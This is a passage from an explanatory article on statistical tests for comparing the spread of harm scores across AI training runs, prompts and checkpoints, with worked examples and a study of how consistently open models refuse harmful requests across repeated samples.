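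The two-group test can also miss differences in less extreme data. *Tests for Standard Deviations (Two or More Samples)*, a paper from the statistical software maker Minitab, cites Pan's 1999 result that for some populations, including normal ones, the probability of detecting a difference can stay far below 1 no matter how large the difference is. Minitab therefore uses a different test for two groups.

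Levene's original version gives an intermediate answer for R. The bad run pulls the mean up to 6, so the distances are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 10. These average 4, the statistic is 2.97, and p is 0.12. The four ordinary runs now look more spread out than P's runs, even though four of P's runs have the same scores. Levene's version has the correct false-positive rate in large samples only if the population's mean and median are equal, which usually requires a symmetric distribution. The Brown–Forsythe version doesn't require this, so it suits skewed harm scores better.

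A third version measures distances from a trimmed mean, the average after removing a fixed share of the scores at each end. The documentation for *levene*, a function in the Python library SciPy, recommends the trimmed mean for heavy-tailed distributions, the median for skewed ones and the ordinary mean for symmetric ones with moderate tails. Gastwirth and colleagues studied a version that averages the middle half of the scores. Trimming makes little difference with five runs. Removing one score from each end leaves 3, 4 and 5 in both P and R, so the trimmed mean is 4 and the test gives the same result as with the median. SciPy's default of 5% per end would remove no scores.

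The Brown–Forsythe test also tends to be too conservative when groups are small and have an odd number of scores. One score in each such group is always the median, so its distance is zero whatever the true spread. Gastwirth and colleagues describe a correction by Hines and Hines that removes this zero and one degree of freedom from each group. For P and Q, the distances become 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4, 2, 2, 4. The statistic rises to 6 × 4.5/5 = 5.4, and p falls from 0.19 to 0.06. For P and R, p barely changes, from 0.40 to 0.39. In a group with an even number of scores, the two smallest distances are always equal, and the correction replaces them with a single value √2 times as large.

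Unequal group sizes also affect the comparison, because scores in a small sample lie closer, on average, to the sample's own mean than to the population mean. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the expected distance from the sample mean is σ√[(2/π)(1 − 1/n)]. If a developer compares five runs of an old method with 20 runs of a new one, the new method's expected distance is about 9% larger even when the true spreads are equal. Dividing each distance by √(1 − 1/n) removes this difference. Gastwirth and colleagues describe similar corrections for distances from the median.

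All these versions compare average distances, not variances. Equal average distances imply equal variances if the two distributions have the same shape, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose one method has a harm rate of 3% in half of its runs and 5% in the other half. Another method has a harm rate of 2% in an eighth of its runs, 4% in three quarters and 6% in the remaining eighth. Both variances are 1, but the average distances are 1 and 0.5. With enough runs, the Brown–Forsythe test would give a significant result even though the variances are equal.

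### Tests based on ranks

Rank tests also limit the influence of outliers, because they use only the order of the distances. Their usual null hypothesis is that the groups have the same distribution apart from a shift in location.

The Fligner–Killeen test follows these steps, as implemented in the R Project's *fligner.test.R*, part of the R statistical software:

1. Subtract each group's median from its scores and take absolute values.
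2. Rank the N absolute values together from smallest to largest, giving tied values their average rank.
3. Replace each rank r with a = Φ⁻¹(½ + r/(2(N + 1))), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding quantile of a standard normal distribution.
4. Compute X² = Σ nᵢ(āᵢ − ā)²/v, where āᵢ is the average of a in group i, ā is the overall average, and v is the sample variance of all the a values.
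5. Compare X² with a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

For P and Q, the distances of 0, 1, 2 and 4 have average ranks of 1.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5, which become 0.17, 0.41, 0.83 and 1.49. These average 0.529 for P and 0.960 for Q, and v is 0.224. The statistic is 10 × 0.216²/0.224 = 2.08, and p is 0.15. For P and R, the statistic is 0.15 and p is 0.70. The bad run has the highest rank, and would still have it if its harm rate had been 7% instead of 16%.

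Conover's squared-ranks test ranks the distances in the same way but uses the squared ranks, r², in place of a, which gives the largest distances more weight. The rest of the calculation is the same. StatsDirect's *Equality (Homogeneity) of Variance*, a guide to statistical software, specifies independent random samples and at least an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in the thing measured. Grades from a judge may not form such a scale. For P and Q, the average squared ranks are 22.25 and 53.45, the statistic is 2.33 and p is 0.13.

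Conover's version measures distances from the mean, but the Wolfram documentation for Mathematica describes a version that uses the median. For P and R, the statistic is 3.47 (p = 0.06) with means and 0.12 (p = 0.73) with medians. Two evaluators could apply a test of the same name to the same ten harm rates and reach very different conclusions, so a report needs to state whether the test used the mean or the median.

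| Test | P and Q: statistic | p | P and R: statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F test | 4.00 | 0.21 | 13.00 | 0.03 |
| Bartlett | 1.59 | 0.21 | 4.72 | 0.03 |
| Bartlett, corrected for kurtosis | 2.42 | 0.12 | 2.19 | 0.14 |
| Levene | 2.06 | 0.19 | 2.97 | 0.12 |
| Brown–Forsythe | 2.06 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Fligner–Killeen | 2.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Squared ranks, from means | 2.33 | 0.13 | 3.47 | 0.06 |
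| Squared ranks, from medians | 2.33 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

None of the tests in the table detects the difference between P and Q. For P and R, an evaluator could get almost any answer by choosing the test after seeing the data, so it is important to choose it beforehand.

Statisticians disagree about rank tests. The documentation for R's *fligner.test* cites a 1981 simulation study by Conover and colleagues in which the Fligner–Killeen test was among the most robust to non-normal data. Boos and Brownie advise against rank tests. They argue that after analysts subtract estimated medians, these tests generally have the correct false-positive rate in large samples only if the distributions are symmetric, and that they lose more power in small samples than theory predicts. Harm rates near zero are usually skewed, so the objection about symmetry applies to them. The 1981 study does not resolve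 the disagreement, because none of its tests was both robust and powerful for the skewed distributions it considered, according to *An update on 'a comparative study of tests for homogeneity of variance'* (2018).

### Permutation and bootstrap versions

All the p-values so far come from theoretical curves, which may be poor approximations with five runs per group. Resampling methods instead estimate from the data how the statistic would vary if the null hypothesis were true.

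A permutation test shuffles the scores between the groups many times, or in every possible way. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. A simple version for the Brown–Forsythe test shuffles the distances from the medians. Ten distances can form two groups of five in 252 ways. For P and Q, 68 of these give a statistic of at least 2.06, so p is 68/252 = 0.27. For P and R, 200 of the 252 give at least 0.79, so p is 0.79. This p-value is high because the distance of 12 is always in one of the groups and usually gives that group a much larger average.

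Shuffling the raw scores is a mistake if the means differ. SciPy's documentation does this in an example with data on tooth growth in guinea pigs given one of three doses of vitamin C. The permutation p-value is about 0.46, compared with 0.53 from the F distribution. But the average growth in the three groups was 10.6, 19.7 and 26.1, so the shuffled groups mix large and small values more than the real groups do. The documentation correctly states the null hypothesis that all three samples come from the same population, which is a stronger claim than equal spread. Safety training usually changes the mean harm rate, so an evaluator who wants to test only the spread needs to subtract each group's centre before shuffling.

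Subtracting the centre makes the test approximate, because the evaluator estimates the centre from the same data. For example, after the median is subtracted, every group of five contains a zero, but a shuffled group may contain two zeros or none. Boos and Brownie report that a permutation test on centred scores still becomes accurate in large samples for a wide class of statistics.

They generally prefer the bootstrap, which works as follows:

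1. Subtract each group's centre from its scores and pool the results, keeping their signs.
2. Draw new groups of the original sizes from the pool, with replacement, so that the same value can appear more than once.
3. Compute the test statistic for the new groups.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data.

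Drawing every group from the same pool makes the null hypothesis true in the resampled data. If the evaluator resampled each group separately, as people usually do to compute confidence intervals, the groups would keep their different spreads and the p-value would be wrong.

Boos and Brownie recommend the Brown–Forsythe test for most uses and its bootstrap version when power matters more than simplicity. But bootstrapping cannot add information that the runs do not contain. For P and R, the pool contains the value 12 only once, so about 35% of the resamples will omit it. The estimated p-value therefore relies on a single run to indicate how often such runs occur.

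### Paired scores and the Pitman–Morgan test

The tests above do not apply when the same runs, or the same prompts, supply both sets of scores, because those scores are usually correlated. The Pitman–Morgan test, which Pitman and Morgan published separately in 1939, handles this case. For scores before and after a change,

Cov(after + before, after − before) = Var(after) − Var(before).

The covariance between the sums (after + before) and the differences (after − before) expands to Var(after) − Var(before), because the two covariances between the before and after scores have opposite signs and cancel. The two variances are therefore equal exactly when the sums and differences are uncorrelated, so the test is an ordinary test for zero correlation.

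Suppose that P's five runs go through a further stage of training and then have Q's harm rates, in the following order.

| Run | Before | After | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | +2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 | −1 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 14 | +2 |

Multiplying each sum's deviation from its mean by the corresponding difference's deviation, then adding the products, gives 30. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a covariance of 7.5, which equals the difference between the two variances, 10 and 2.5. The correlation between the sums and differences is 30/√(86 × 14) = 0.865. To test it, analysts compute t = r√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)], which is 2.98 here, and compare it with a t distribution with n − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom. This gives p = 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the unpaired F test on the same scores.

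Pairing helps because the before and after scores have a correlation of 0.9. If F is the variance ratio and c is the correlation between the paired scores, the correlation between their sums and differences is (F − 1)/√[(F + 1)² − 4c²F]. When F is 4, this correlation is 0.6 if c is 0 and rises towards 1 as c approaches 1.

The test is as sensitive to outliers as the F test. If P's runs have R's harm rates after the further training, four rates stay the same and one rises from 6 to 16. The sums are 4, 6, 8, 10 and 22, and the differences are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.95 and p is 0.01, even though only one run's rate changed.

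Wilcox (2015), in *Comparing the variances of two dependent variables*, examined why the Pitman–Morgan test gives wrong false-positive rates when scores have heavy tails. Suppose extremely high scores are equally likely before and after. An extreme score always produces a large sum, but the difference is large and positive if the score came after and large and negative if it came before. Differences therefore vary much more among large sums than among small ones. The true correlation between sums and differences is still zero, but the usual formula for its uncertainty assumes equal variation throughout, so the result is too small. Wilcox proposed an alternative that performed well in simulations where the original test failed. His later paper, *Comparing the variances or robust measures of scale of two dependent variables* (2022), refers to a version of the Pitman–Morgan test that allows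 for this unequal variation and appears to perform relatively well.

A simpler remedy is to use ranks. In *Tests for equality of variances for paired data* (1987), McCulloch found that nonparametric tests, which do not assume normality, are much safer than the original test and almost as efficient. An implementation listed on RDocumentation, a reference site for R software, can use Spearman's correlation, which here is the correlation between the ranks of the sums and those of the differences. For the P and Q pairs, Spearman's correlation is 0.95. Only two of the 30 distinct ways of matching the ranks give a correlation this strong in either direction, so p is 0.07. For the P and R pairs, the only run that changed has the largest sum. If the ranks were unrelated, that run would have the largest or the smallest sum with probability 2/5, so p is 0.40. However, a zero rank correlation is not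 exactly equivalent to equal variances, especially for skewed scores.

Another option is a paired version of the Brown–Forsythe test. The evaluator computes each score's distance from the median of its set and applies a paired t-test to the changes in distance. This gives p = 0.11 for P versus Q and p = 0.37 for P versus R.

### Trends over training stages

A developer may expect the spread to change steadily over several stages of training. A general test of equal spread ignores the order of the stages, so it wastes information. Gastwirth and colleagues propose giving each stage a score wᵢ, such as 1, 2 and 3, and fitting a straight line to the distances from the stage medians. The slope is

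β = Σ nᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)(z̄ᵢ − z̄) / Σ nᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)².

The null hypothesis is a slope of zero. A positive slope means the spread tends to grow from stage to stage, and a negative slope means it tends to shrink.

Suppose P, Q and R are separate sets of runs that the developer stopped after the first, second and third stages. The average distances are 1.2, 2.4 and 3.2, so the slope is (3.2 − 1.2)/2 = 1 percentage point per stage. An ordinary regression test of the slope gives p = 0.30, while the Brown–Forsythe test for any difference among the three groups gives p = 0.60. The regression test provides stronger evidence from the same data, but R's outlier still makes the slope very uncertain.

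Gastwirth and colleagues found a similar gain with measurements of clay pots from three communities in the Philippines. Archaeologists had predicted that pots would become more uniform as potters became more specialised. The p-values from the trend tests were between 0.0001 and 0.0004, less than half those from the corresponding general tests. Equally spaced scores work well for many kinds of steady trend, but a developer who expects a particular curve can choose scores to match it, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

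This test assumes that the scores at each stage come from different runs. But developers often save several checkpoints from the same run, and a run that is unusually harmful at one stage will probably be unusual at the next. One way to allow for this is to subtract each stage's median from its scores, shuffle the stage labels within each run, and compare the observed slope with the slopes from the shuffled data. This method assumes that all pairs of stages are equally correlated, though neighbouring checkpoints are often more alike.

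### Effect sizes for spread

A p-value combines the size of a difference with the amount of data, so an evaluator should also report how large the difference is. The most direct measure is the log ratio of standard deviations, ln(s₂/s₁). It is zero when the spreads are equal, and doubling or halving the standard deviation moves it by the same amount, 0.69, in opposite directions. For independent, normally distributed scores, its standard error is about

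√[1/(2(n₁ − 1)) + 1/(2(n₂ − 1))],

which is 0.5 with five runs per group. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. If the groups differ in size, analysts also add 1/(2(n₂ − 1)) − 1/(2(n₁ − 1)) to the log ratio to correct a small bias.

The log ratio of coefficients of variation measures the change in spread relative to the mean. It equals ln(s₂/s₁) − ln(m₂/m₁), where m₁ and m₂ are the means. Its squared standard error is the squared standard error of the first log ratio plus s₁²/(n₁m₁²) + s₂²/(n₂m₂²), because the means are uncertain too. Taking the exponential of a log ratio and its limits converts them to ordinary ratios.

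| Comparison | Log ratio of standard deviations (95% interval) | As a ratio | Log ratio of coefficients of variation (95% interval) | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q relative to P | 0.69 (−0.29 to 1.67) | 2.0 (0.75 to 5.3) | 0.69 (−0.56 to 1.94) | 2.0 (0.57 to 7.0) |
| R relative to P | 1.28 (0.30 to 2.26) | 3.6 (1.4 to 9.6) | 0.88 (−0.45 to 2.21) | 2.4 (0.63 to 9.1) |

The data are compatible with Q's spread being somewhat smaller than P's or five times as large, which is much more informative than "p = 0.21". For R, the ratio is smaller when spread is measured relative to the mean, because the bad run also raised the mean from 4 to 6. The formula for this second ratio treats a sample's mean and standard deviation as independent, which is true for normally distributed scores but not for skewed ones, where one extreme run raises both.

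Outliers make the intervals too narrow, for the same reason they make the F test unreliable. With the estimated kurtosis of 5.3 for P and R, the standard error of the first log ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and the interval for the ratio widens to 0.86–15, which includes 1. Minitab criticises a related method by Bonett because it pools the groups to estimate kurtosis, which is unreliable when the variances differ. Such an interval can be used to test whether the variances are equal, but it may not contain the true ratio 95% of the time. Bootstrapping each group separately avoids the pooling, but five runs are too few for it to work well.

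Paired scores need an interval that accounts for their correlation. RDocumentation lists an implementation of the Pitman–Morgan test that returns such an interval for the ratio of variances. For the P and Q pairs, the interval for the ratio of standard deviations is 0.96 to 4.2, compared with 0.65 to 6.2 from the unpaired F test. Without pairing, a developer who observed a doubled standard deviation would need about ten runs per method for the interval to exclude equal spread, even if the harm rates were normally distributed.

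## What simulations show about skewed, bounded and outlier-prone scores

Statisticians compare variance tests by simulation, drawing thousands of samples from known distributions and counting how often each test reports a difference. That share is the test's false-positive rate if the true spreads are equal, and its power if they differ. The false-positive rate should be close to 5% at the usual significance level. Safety scores are hard for these tests because most scores tend to lie near the harmless end of the scale, with a few far from it.

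### How kurtosis distorts the F test

The F test in effect uses 2/n as the variance of the logarithm of a sample variance, whatever the kurtosis. At a kurtosis of 9 the true variance is about 8/n, so the true standard error is twice the one the test uses. A difference that the test calculates as 1.96 standard errors from zero is therefore 0.98 true standard errors away. Chance produces a difference at least that large about 33% of the time, which is the false-positive rate of the nominal 5% test.

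George Box explained this problem in 1953, in the paper that introduced the word "robustness" to statistics. Researchers at the time often tested for equal variances before comparing means. Boos and Brownie recount that Box compared this to going out in a rowing boat to find out whether the sea is calm enough for an ocean liner. Gastwirth and colleagues add that he thought Bartlett's test was a better test of normality than of equal variances.

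Harm grades can easily have a kurtosis of 9. If a judge gives 80% of answers a grade of 1, 10% a grade of 2, 5% a grade of 3, 3% a grade of 4 and 2% a grade of 5, the kurtosis is 9.3. Yes-or-no scores with a harm rate of 5% have a kurtosis of 18, which would give the F test a false-positive rate of about 50%.

The test gives fewer false positives than intended when scores fill the whole scale. If the five grades are equally common, the kurtosis is 1.7 and the false-positive rate is about 0.1%. The test would then miss many real differences in spread.

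### False positives and power in simulations

In 1974, Brown and Forsythe tested their median-based version of Levene's test on data that included a moderately skewed distribution, the chi-square with four degrees of freedom. The false-positive rate stayed near its nominal level in every condition. With equal group sizes, a sample size of 40 and a 4-to-1 ratio in spread, the test detected the difference more than 80% of the time.

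Conover, Johnson and Johnson (1981) ran the best-known comparison, which tried 56 tests in 60 scenarios. StatsRef's *Tests of homogeneity*, an online statistics reference, lists Levene's test and two Fligner–Killeen rank tests as the three that did best on robustness and power together. Other tests failed on skewed data. Bartlett's test with the kurtosis correction kept its false-positive rate close to 5% for symmetric distributions, but Boos and Brownie report that the rate reached 17% for four groups of ten scores from a strongly skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. The correction probably fails there because ten scores per group are too few to estimate kurtosis well.

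None of the 56 tests was both robust and powerful for skewed scores. *An update on 'a comparative study of tests for homogeneity of variance'* examined 12 further variations and found 10 that were robust for such data. Robustness alone is not enough, because a test can avoid false positives and still miss real differences in spread.

Lim and Loh (1996) found that the Brown–Forsythe test often had a false-positive rate well below 5%, which reduced its power. Bootstrapping the p-value corrected much of this. For roughly symmetric distributions, Shoemaker (2003) preferred tests that adjust for kurtosis. His simulations and Lim and Loh's both showed that these tests had good power with up to four groups, but Boos and Brownie found that they had less power than the Brown–Forsythe test with eight or more. The kurtosis-adjusted tests are therefore a reasonable choice for comparing a few training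 methods with symmetric scores, but a poor one for harm scores near the floor.

Boos and Brownie also cite calculations by Klotz in 1962 that show how much efficiency a test can lose by using ranks in small normal samples. A rank test that should match the F test in large samples had an efficiency of 0.80 when one standard deviation was 1.5 times the other, and 0.64 when it was four times the other. An efficiency of 0.64 means that the F test could do the same job with about 64% as many scores.

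Their example with real data shows how much the choice of test can matter. Biologists measured the amount of pheromone in female moths, some of which had mated and received a hormone injection. In one pair of groups, the standard deviation was 261 nanograms for 13 virgin moths and 101 nanograms for 23 injected moths. The estimated kurtosis was 8.7. Bartlett's test gave a p-value below 0.001, while five robust tests gave values between 0.02 and 0.06. Across all eight groups, Bartlett's test gave 0.002 and the robust tests gave between 0.14 and 0.39. An analyst using only Bartlett's test would have been confident that the spread differed among the eight groups, but none of the robust tests supports that conclusion.

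Most of these simulations gave every group the same shape of distribution. Safety training may well change the shape, for example by turning roughly symmetric grades into skewed ones. In *The robusTest package*, Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022) simulated groups with different shapes, drawing about a third of the scores from a normal distribution and the rest from an exponential one, which is strongly skewed. Both distributions had a variance of 1, so any significant difference in variance was a false positive.

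| Total number of scores | F test | Brown–Forsythe | Welch-type test on squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14.5% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 15.2% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 16.1% | 15.5% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 16.1% | 19.6% | 5.3% |

The Brown–Forsythe test gets worse with more data because it compares average distances from the median, which are 0.80 for the normal distribution and 0.69 for the exponential one.

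Ammous and colleagues recommend taking each score's squared distance from its group mean and comparing the groups' averages with Welch's method, which does not assume that the squared distances vary equally in each group. This tests the variances themselves, but it relies on large samples, and the smallest simulation had 60 scores. Squaring also gives outliers a lot of influence, so I don't expect the results in the table to hold for five training runs per method.

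The simulation study *Comparison of General Linear Model Approaches to Testing Variance Heterogeneity* also found that most tests had unstable false-positive rates when the groups differed greatly in kurtosis. Its results favoured the Brown–Forsythe distances when all groups had the same heavy-tailed shape and equal sizes. O'Brien's test had more power when the smaller groups had the larger variances. It uses squared distances from the mean, adjusted so that their average in each group equals the sample variance.

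### Mean, median or trimmed mean

The mean was a poor centre for skewed scores in all the simulations, but researchers reached different conclusions about what should replace it. Conover and colleagues favoured the median, as did Lim and Loh. Gastwirth and colleagues compared the mean, the median and the average of the middle half of the scores in tests for a trend in spread, using normal, exponential, heavy-tailed t and skewed chi-square distributions. In small and moderate samples, the average of the middle half gave false-positive rates closest to 5% for every distribution. The mean gave too many false positives, especially with heavy tails or skew, and the median gave too few, especially with normal scores.

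Gastwirth and colleagues note, however, that unless the true centres are known, their trend test is guaranteed to have the correct false-positive rate in large samples only with medians. The trimmed mean therefore seems better for a handful of runs and the median for hundreds of prompts, though the evidence for the trimmed mean comes from only one small simulation study of trend tests. An evaluator who wants to avoid the choice can use medians with bootstrap p-values, which reduces the median's main disadvantage in small samples.

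### When most scores are at the floor

None of these centres solves a common problem in safety evaluations, which is that more than half of the scores in a group can be at the minimum possible score. The group's median is then that minimum, so each score's distance from the median is the score minus the minimum. If this is true of both groups, the Brown–Forsythe test is an ordinary test for a difference between two means.

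Suppose two models each give ten answers, graded from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | six 1s and four 2s | nine 1s and one 5 |
| Mean | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Model D's variance is six times Model C's, and only Model D gave a severely harmful answer. The Brown–Forsythe statistic is exactly zero, and it would still be zero if each model gave 10,000 answers in the same proportions. Levene's original test does slightly better because the average distances from the mean differ (0.48 for Model C and 0.72 for Model D), but its p-value is 0.47. In the Fligner–Killeen test, Model C wrongly appears more spread out (p = 0.32) because four of its answers have high ranks, compared with one of Model D's. Ranking the answers preserves only the fact that the grade of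 5 is the highest, not how far it is above the others, and 15 of the 20 answers are tied at the floor.

The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose a judge marks 200 answers from each of two models as harmful (1) or harmless (0), and the harm rates are 10% and 20%. Both medians are zero, so the average distances from the median are 0.1 and 0.2, the same as the harm rates. The Brown–Forsythe statistic is 7.96 and p is 0.005. An evaluator could report this as strong evidence of a change in spread, even though the test only compared the two harm rates.

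A trimmed mean that keeps the middle half of the scores has the same problem once three quarters of them are at the floor. In many safety evaluations, the share of scores at the floor is well above three quarters.

If only one of the two groups has its median at the floor, the test compares distances again, but the floor effect distorts them. In the earlier example where retraining made every answer up to two grades less harmful, the average distance from the median falls from 1.2 to 0.6. With enough answers, the Brown–Forsythe test would show a significant fall in spread, even though the judge's scale alone caused it.

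When many scores are at the floor, an evaluator should probably not rely on a single variance test. They could instead compare the share of answers above the floor, then separately compare how severe those answers are. Model C has 40% of its answers above the floor, all graded 2, while Model D has 10%, a single answer graded 5. This describes the difference clearly, but one severe answer is too little evidence for a conclusion about Model D. Comparing severity also needs care because the two models may have scored above the floor on different prompts. The evaluator could also collect many answers to each prompt and analyse the prompt averages, which have fewer ties.

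### Very small groups and shared prompts

Researchers often train only two or three runs per method because of the cost. With two runs per method, each group's median is halfway between its two scores, so both scores are equally far from it. The denominator of the Brown–Forsythe statistic is then zero, and the test has no meaningful result.

With three runs in each of two groups, the test can never give a significant result. One distance in each group is always zero, which adds variation within the groups and keeps the statistic at or below 4. It reaches 4 if, for example, one method has harm rates of 0%, 20% and 40% and the other has 20% every time, which gives a p-value of 0.12. Hines and Hines's correction removes the zeros and therefore this limit, but it leaves so few degrees of freedom that the statistic must exceed 18.5 to be significant.

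Gastwirth and colleagues describe the median-based Brown–Forsythe test as quite conservative with up to ten scores per group. For a developer with five seeds per method, a non-significant result is therefore even weaker evidence of equal spread than the nominal 5% level suggests.

Testing both models on the same prompts causes a different error. When two models' scores are correlated, so are their sample variances, and the difference between the variances varies less from sample to sample than an unpaired test assumes. With normal scores and a correlation of 0.6, the F test's false-positive rate falls from 5% to about 1.4%, and at 0.9 it is almost zero. The test also loses power to detect real differences.

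Treating repeated answers to one prompt as independent raises the F test's false-positive rate. Suppose each of two models gives ten answers to each of 100 prompts, with different prompts for each model. If nearly all the variation lies between prompts, the evaluator has about 100 independent scores per model, but the F test is calculated as if there were 1,000. With normal scores, its false-positive rate would be about 54%.

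Methods for more than two sets of paired scores are less developed. Gastwirth and colleagues discuss a study in which 40 people took eye tests at three levels of blur. The researchers ignored the pairing and used Levene's original test, as was common in their field. In 1996, Schaalje and Despain surveyed methods for such designs, in which the people correspond to prompts in a safety evaluation. A method by Wilcox performed well when differences between people were mild. For strong differences, Schaalje and Despain recommended a variant of Levene's test, but only for symmetric distributions. There is therefore no established method for comparing the spread of skewed harm scores across several training stages tested on the same prompts.

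### How many scores a variance test needs

The large-sample variance of a log sample variance, (kurtosis − 1)/n, also gives a rough sample size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference between the log variances must be about 2.8 standard errors. With equal groups of n scores and a true variance ratio of V, this gives

n ≈ 1 + 15.7 × (kurtosis − 1)/(ln V)².

If the standard deviation doubles, V is 4. For normally distributed scores, n is then 17.3, so a developer needs about 17 or 18 training runs per method.

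| True ratio of standard deviations | Scores per group, normal | Kurtosis 5 | Kurtosis 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 27 |
| 2 | 18 | 34 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 49 | 97 | 192 |
| 1.2 | 237 | 473 | 945 |

These figures are approximate, especially for small groups, and apply to a test that uses the correct kurtosis. The Brown–Forsythe test needs a similar number of scores. By the same kind of calculation, it would need about 23 scores per group to detect a doubled standard deviation if the scores are normal, and about 50 if they are exponential (kurtosis 9). The exponential figure is lower than the 67 in the table because the test uses absolute distances, which give extreme scores less weight than squared distances do.

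An evaluator can usually collect hundreds of prompts, which is enough to detect moderate changes in the spread of scores across prompts. Few developers will train 50 models by each method to study the spread across seeds, and with the usual three to five seeds, a variance test can detect only very large differences.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equal spread

Researchers often run a variance test hoping for a non-significant result, because another part of their analysis assumes equal variances. For example, *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding how many answers a language model should generate for each question while it is trained to solve mathematics problems. The method favours questions whose answers would otherwise make the training updates noisiest.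 In their experiments, the researchers assumed that a quantity related to the size of these updates has the same variance for every question.

Nguyen and colleagues checked their assumption of equal variances on 600 questions with 16 answers each, at the start of training, after half a pass through the training data and after a full pass. For the quantity in their main analysis, Levene's test with medians as the centres gave p-values of 0.27, 0.48 and 0.38. O'Brien's test gave 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24. Since all of these exceed 0.05, they conclude that the tests support the assumption.

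That conclusion does not follow from the p-values alone, because the data may be equally compatible with unequal variances. The strength of this evidence depends on which differences the test would have detected. If the 9,600 values were independent and normally distributed, the test would usually have detected standard deviations that varied by about 10% from question to question, but it would usually have missed a single question whose standard deviation was twice that of the others.

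So the result is probably better evidence than a non-significant comparison of five seeds. But the accuracy of the p-values is uncertain, because Gastwirth and colleagues say that tests with many small groups still need thorough analysis. With 600 groups, even a slight conservative bias in each could noticeably reduce the chance of a significant result. The test also used the sizes of training updates, not the scores of answers, so it isn't evidence about the spread of harm scores.

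Equivalence testing is the appropriate method for showing that two spreads are nearly equal. The evaluator first chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, for example a ratio of standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.25. The null hypothesis is that the true ratio lies outside this range, rather than that the spreads are equal, and the evaluator tests each limit separately at the 5% level. Equivalently, and more simply, the evaluator can compute a 90% confidence interval for the ratio and claim near-equality only if the whole interval lies within the range.

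With five normally distributed runs per method and identical observed standard deviations, the 90% interval for their ratio would extend from about 0.40 to 2.5, so the developer could not conclude that the true standard deviations are within a factor of two of each other. If the true spreads were equal, the developer would need about 170 runs per method for an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25, or about 690 if the kurtosis were 9. By contrast, the antidepressant trials that Volkmann and colleagues combined had enough patients for a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.02, which would pass almost any reasonable equivalence test.

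To compare many groups, such as 600 questions, the evaluator could set a limit on how much the true standard deviations vary between groups and check whether the upper confidence bound on that variation falls below it. The acceptable limit depends on the purpose. A 25% difference in spread may be harmless for a formula that only decides how many answers to generate, but it could matter a great deal when estimating how often a model gives extremely harmful answers. Evaluators need to choose the limit before seeing the data, because they can make almost any result pass by raising it afterwards.

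## Evidence from repeated answers by one model

The simplest way to study spread is to give one model the same prompt many times. Because the checkpoint and prompt don't change, any variation in the scores comes from random word choice, rounding differences or the judge. Repeating this with many prompts also shows whether a model's failures are scattered over all of them, like Model A's, or confined to a few, like Model B's.

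### Repeated refusal decisions

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, applied this design to refusals. The test used 876 direct requests for harmful help, taken from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench, and four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. The seeds fix the random choice of words in an answer, not the randomness in training. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

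Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its answers that have the most common label. If a prompt gets 15 refusals, three partial answers and two fully compliant ones, its index is 0.75. Larsen calls it a flip when a prompt's answers receive more than one label. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped, and 6.7% to 12.0% had an index below 0.8.

Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. When calculated from the five answers at a single temperature, the index averaged 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1, and the share of prompts with a flip rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. Larsen tested the change in the index with the Friedman test, a rank test for repeated measurements on the same items, and found p < 0.001. This is close to a formal test of spread in safety scores, and it correctly treats the prompts as paired. However, it compares sampling temperatures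 rather than models or training methods, and it cannot separate a change in consistency from a change in how often the models comply.

Flip rates also depend on the judge, because one odd label out of 20 counts as a flip. A judge that mislabelled 1% of answers at random would produce flips on 18% of prompts even if the model always gave the same answer. Larsen could check the judge on prompts where a model's five answers at temperature 0 were identical character for character. The judge gave mixed labels to one of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 and to nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least nine of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. Judge noise probably explains little of the instability for Llama 3.1, but it may explain a good deal of it for Qwen 2.5.

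A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same label as Claude on 89.1% of the answers from those two models. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as the amount of judge noise, since the filter also removes answers that really were borderline. The flip rate also depended on the labels used. It was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

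### What a single answer misses

Larsen also calculated how often the label of a single answer matched the majority label of the 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the larger Llama model as the judge, it matched 92.5% of the time. The majority label of three answers matched 95.1% of the time, and that of ten answers 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

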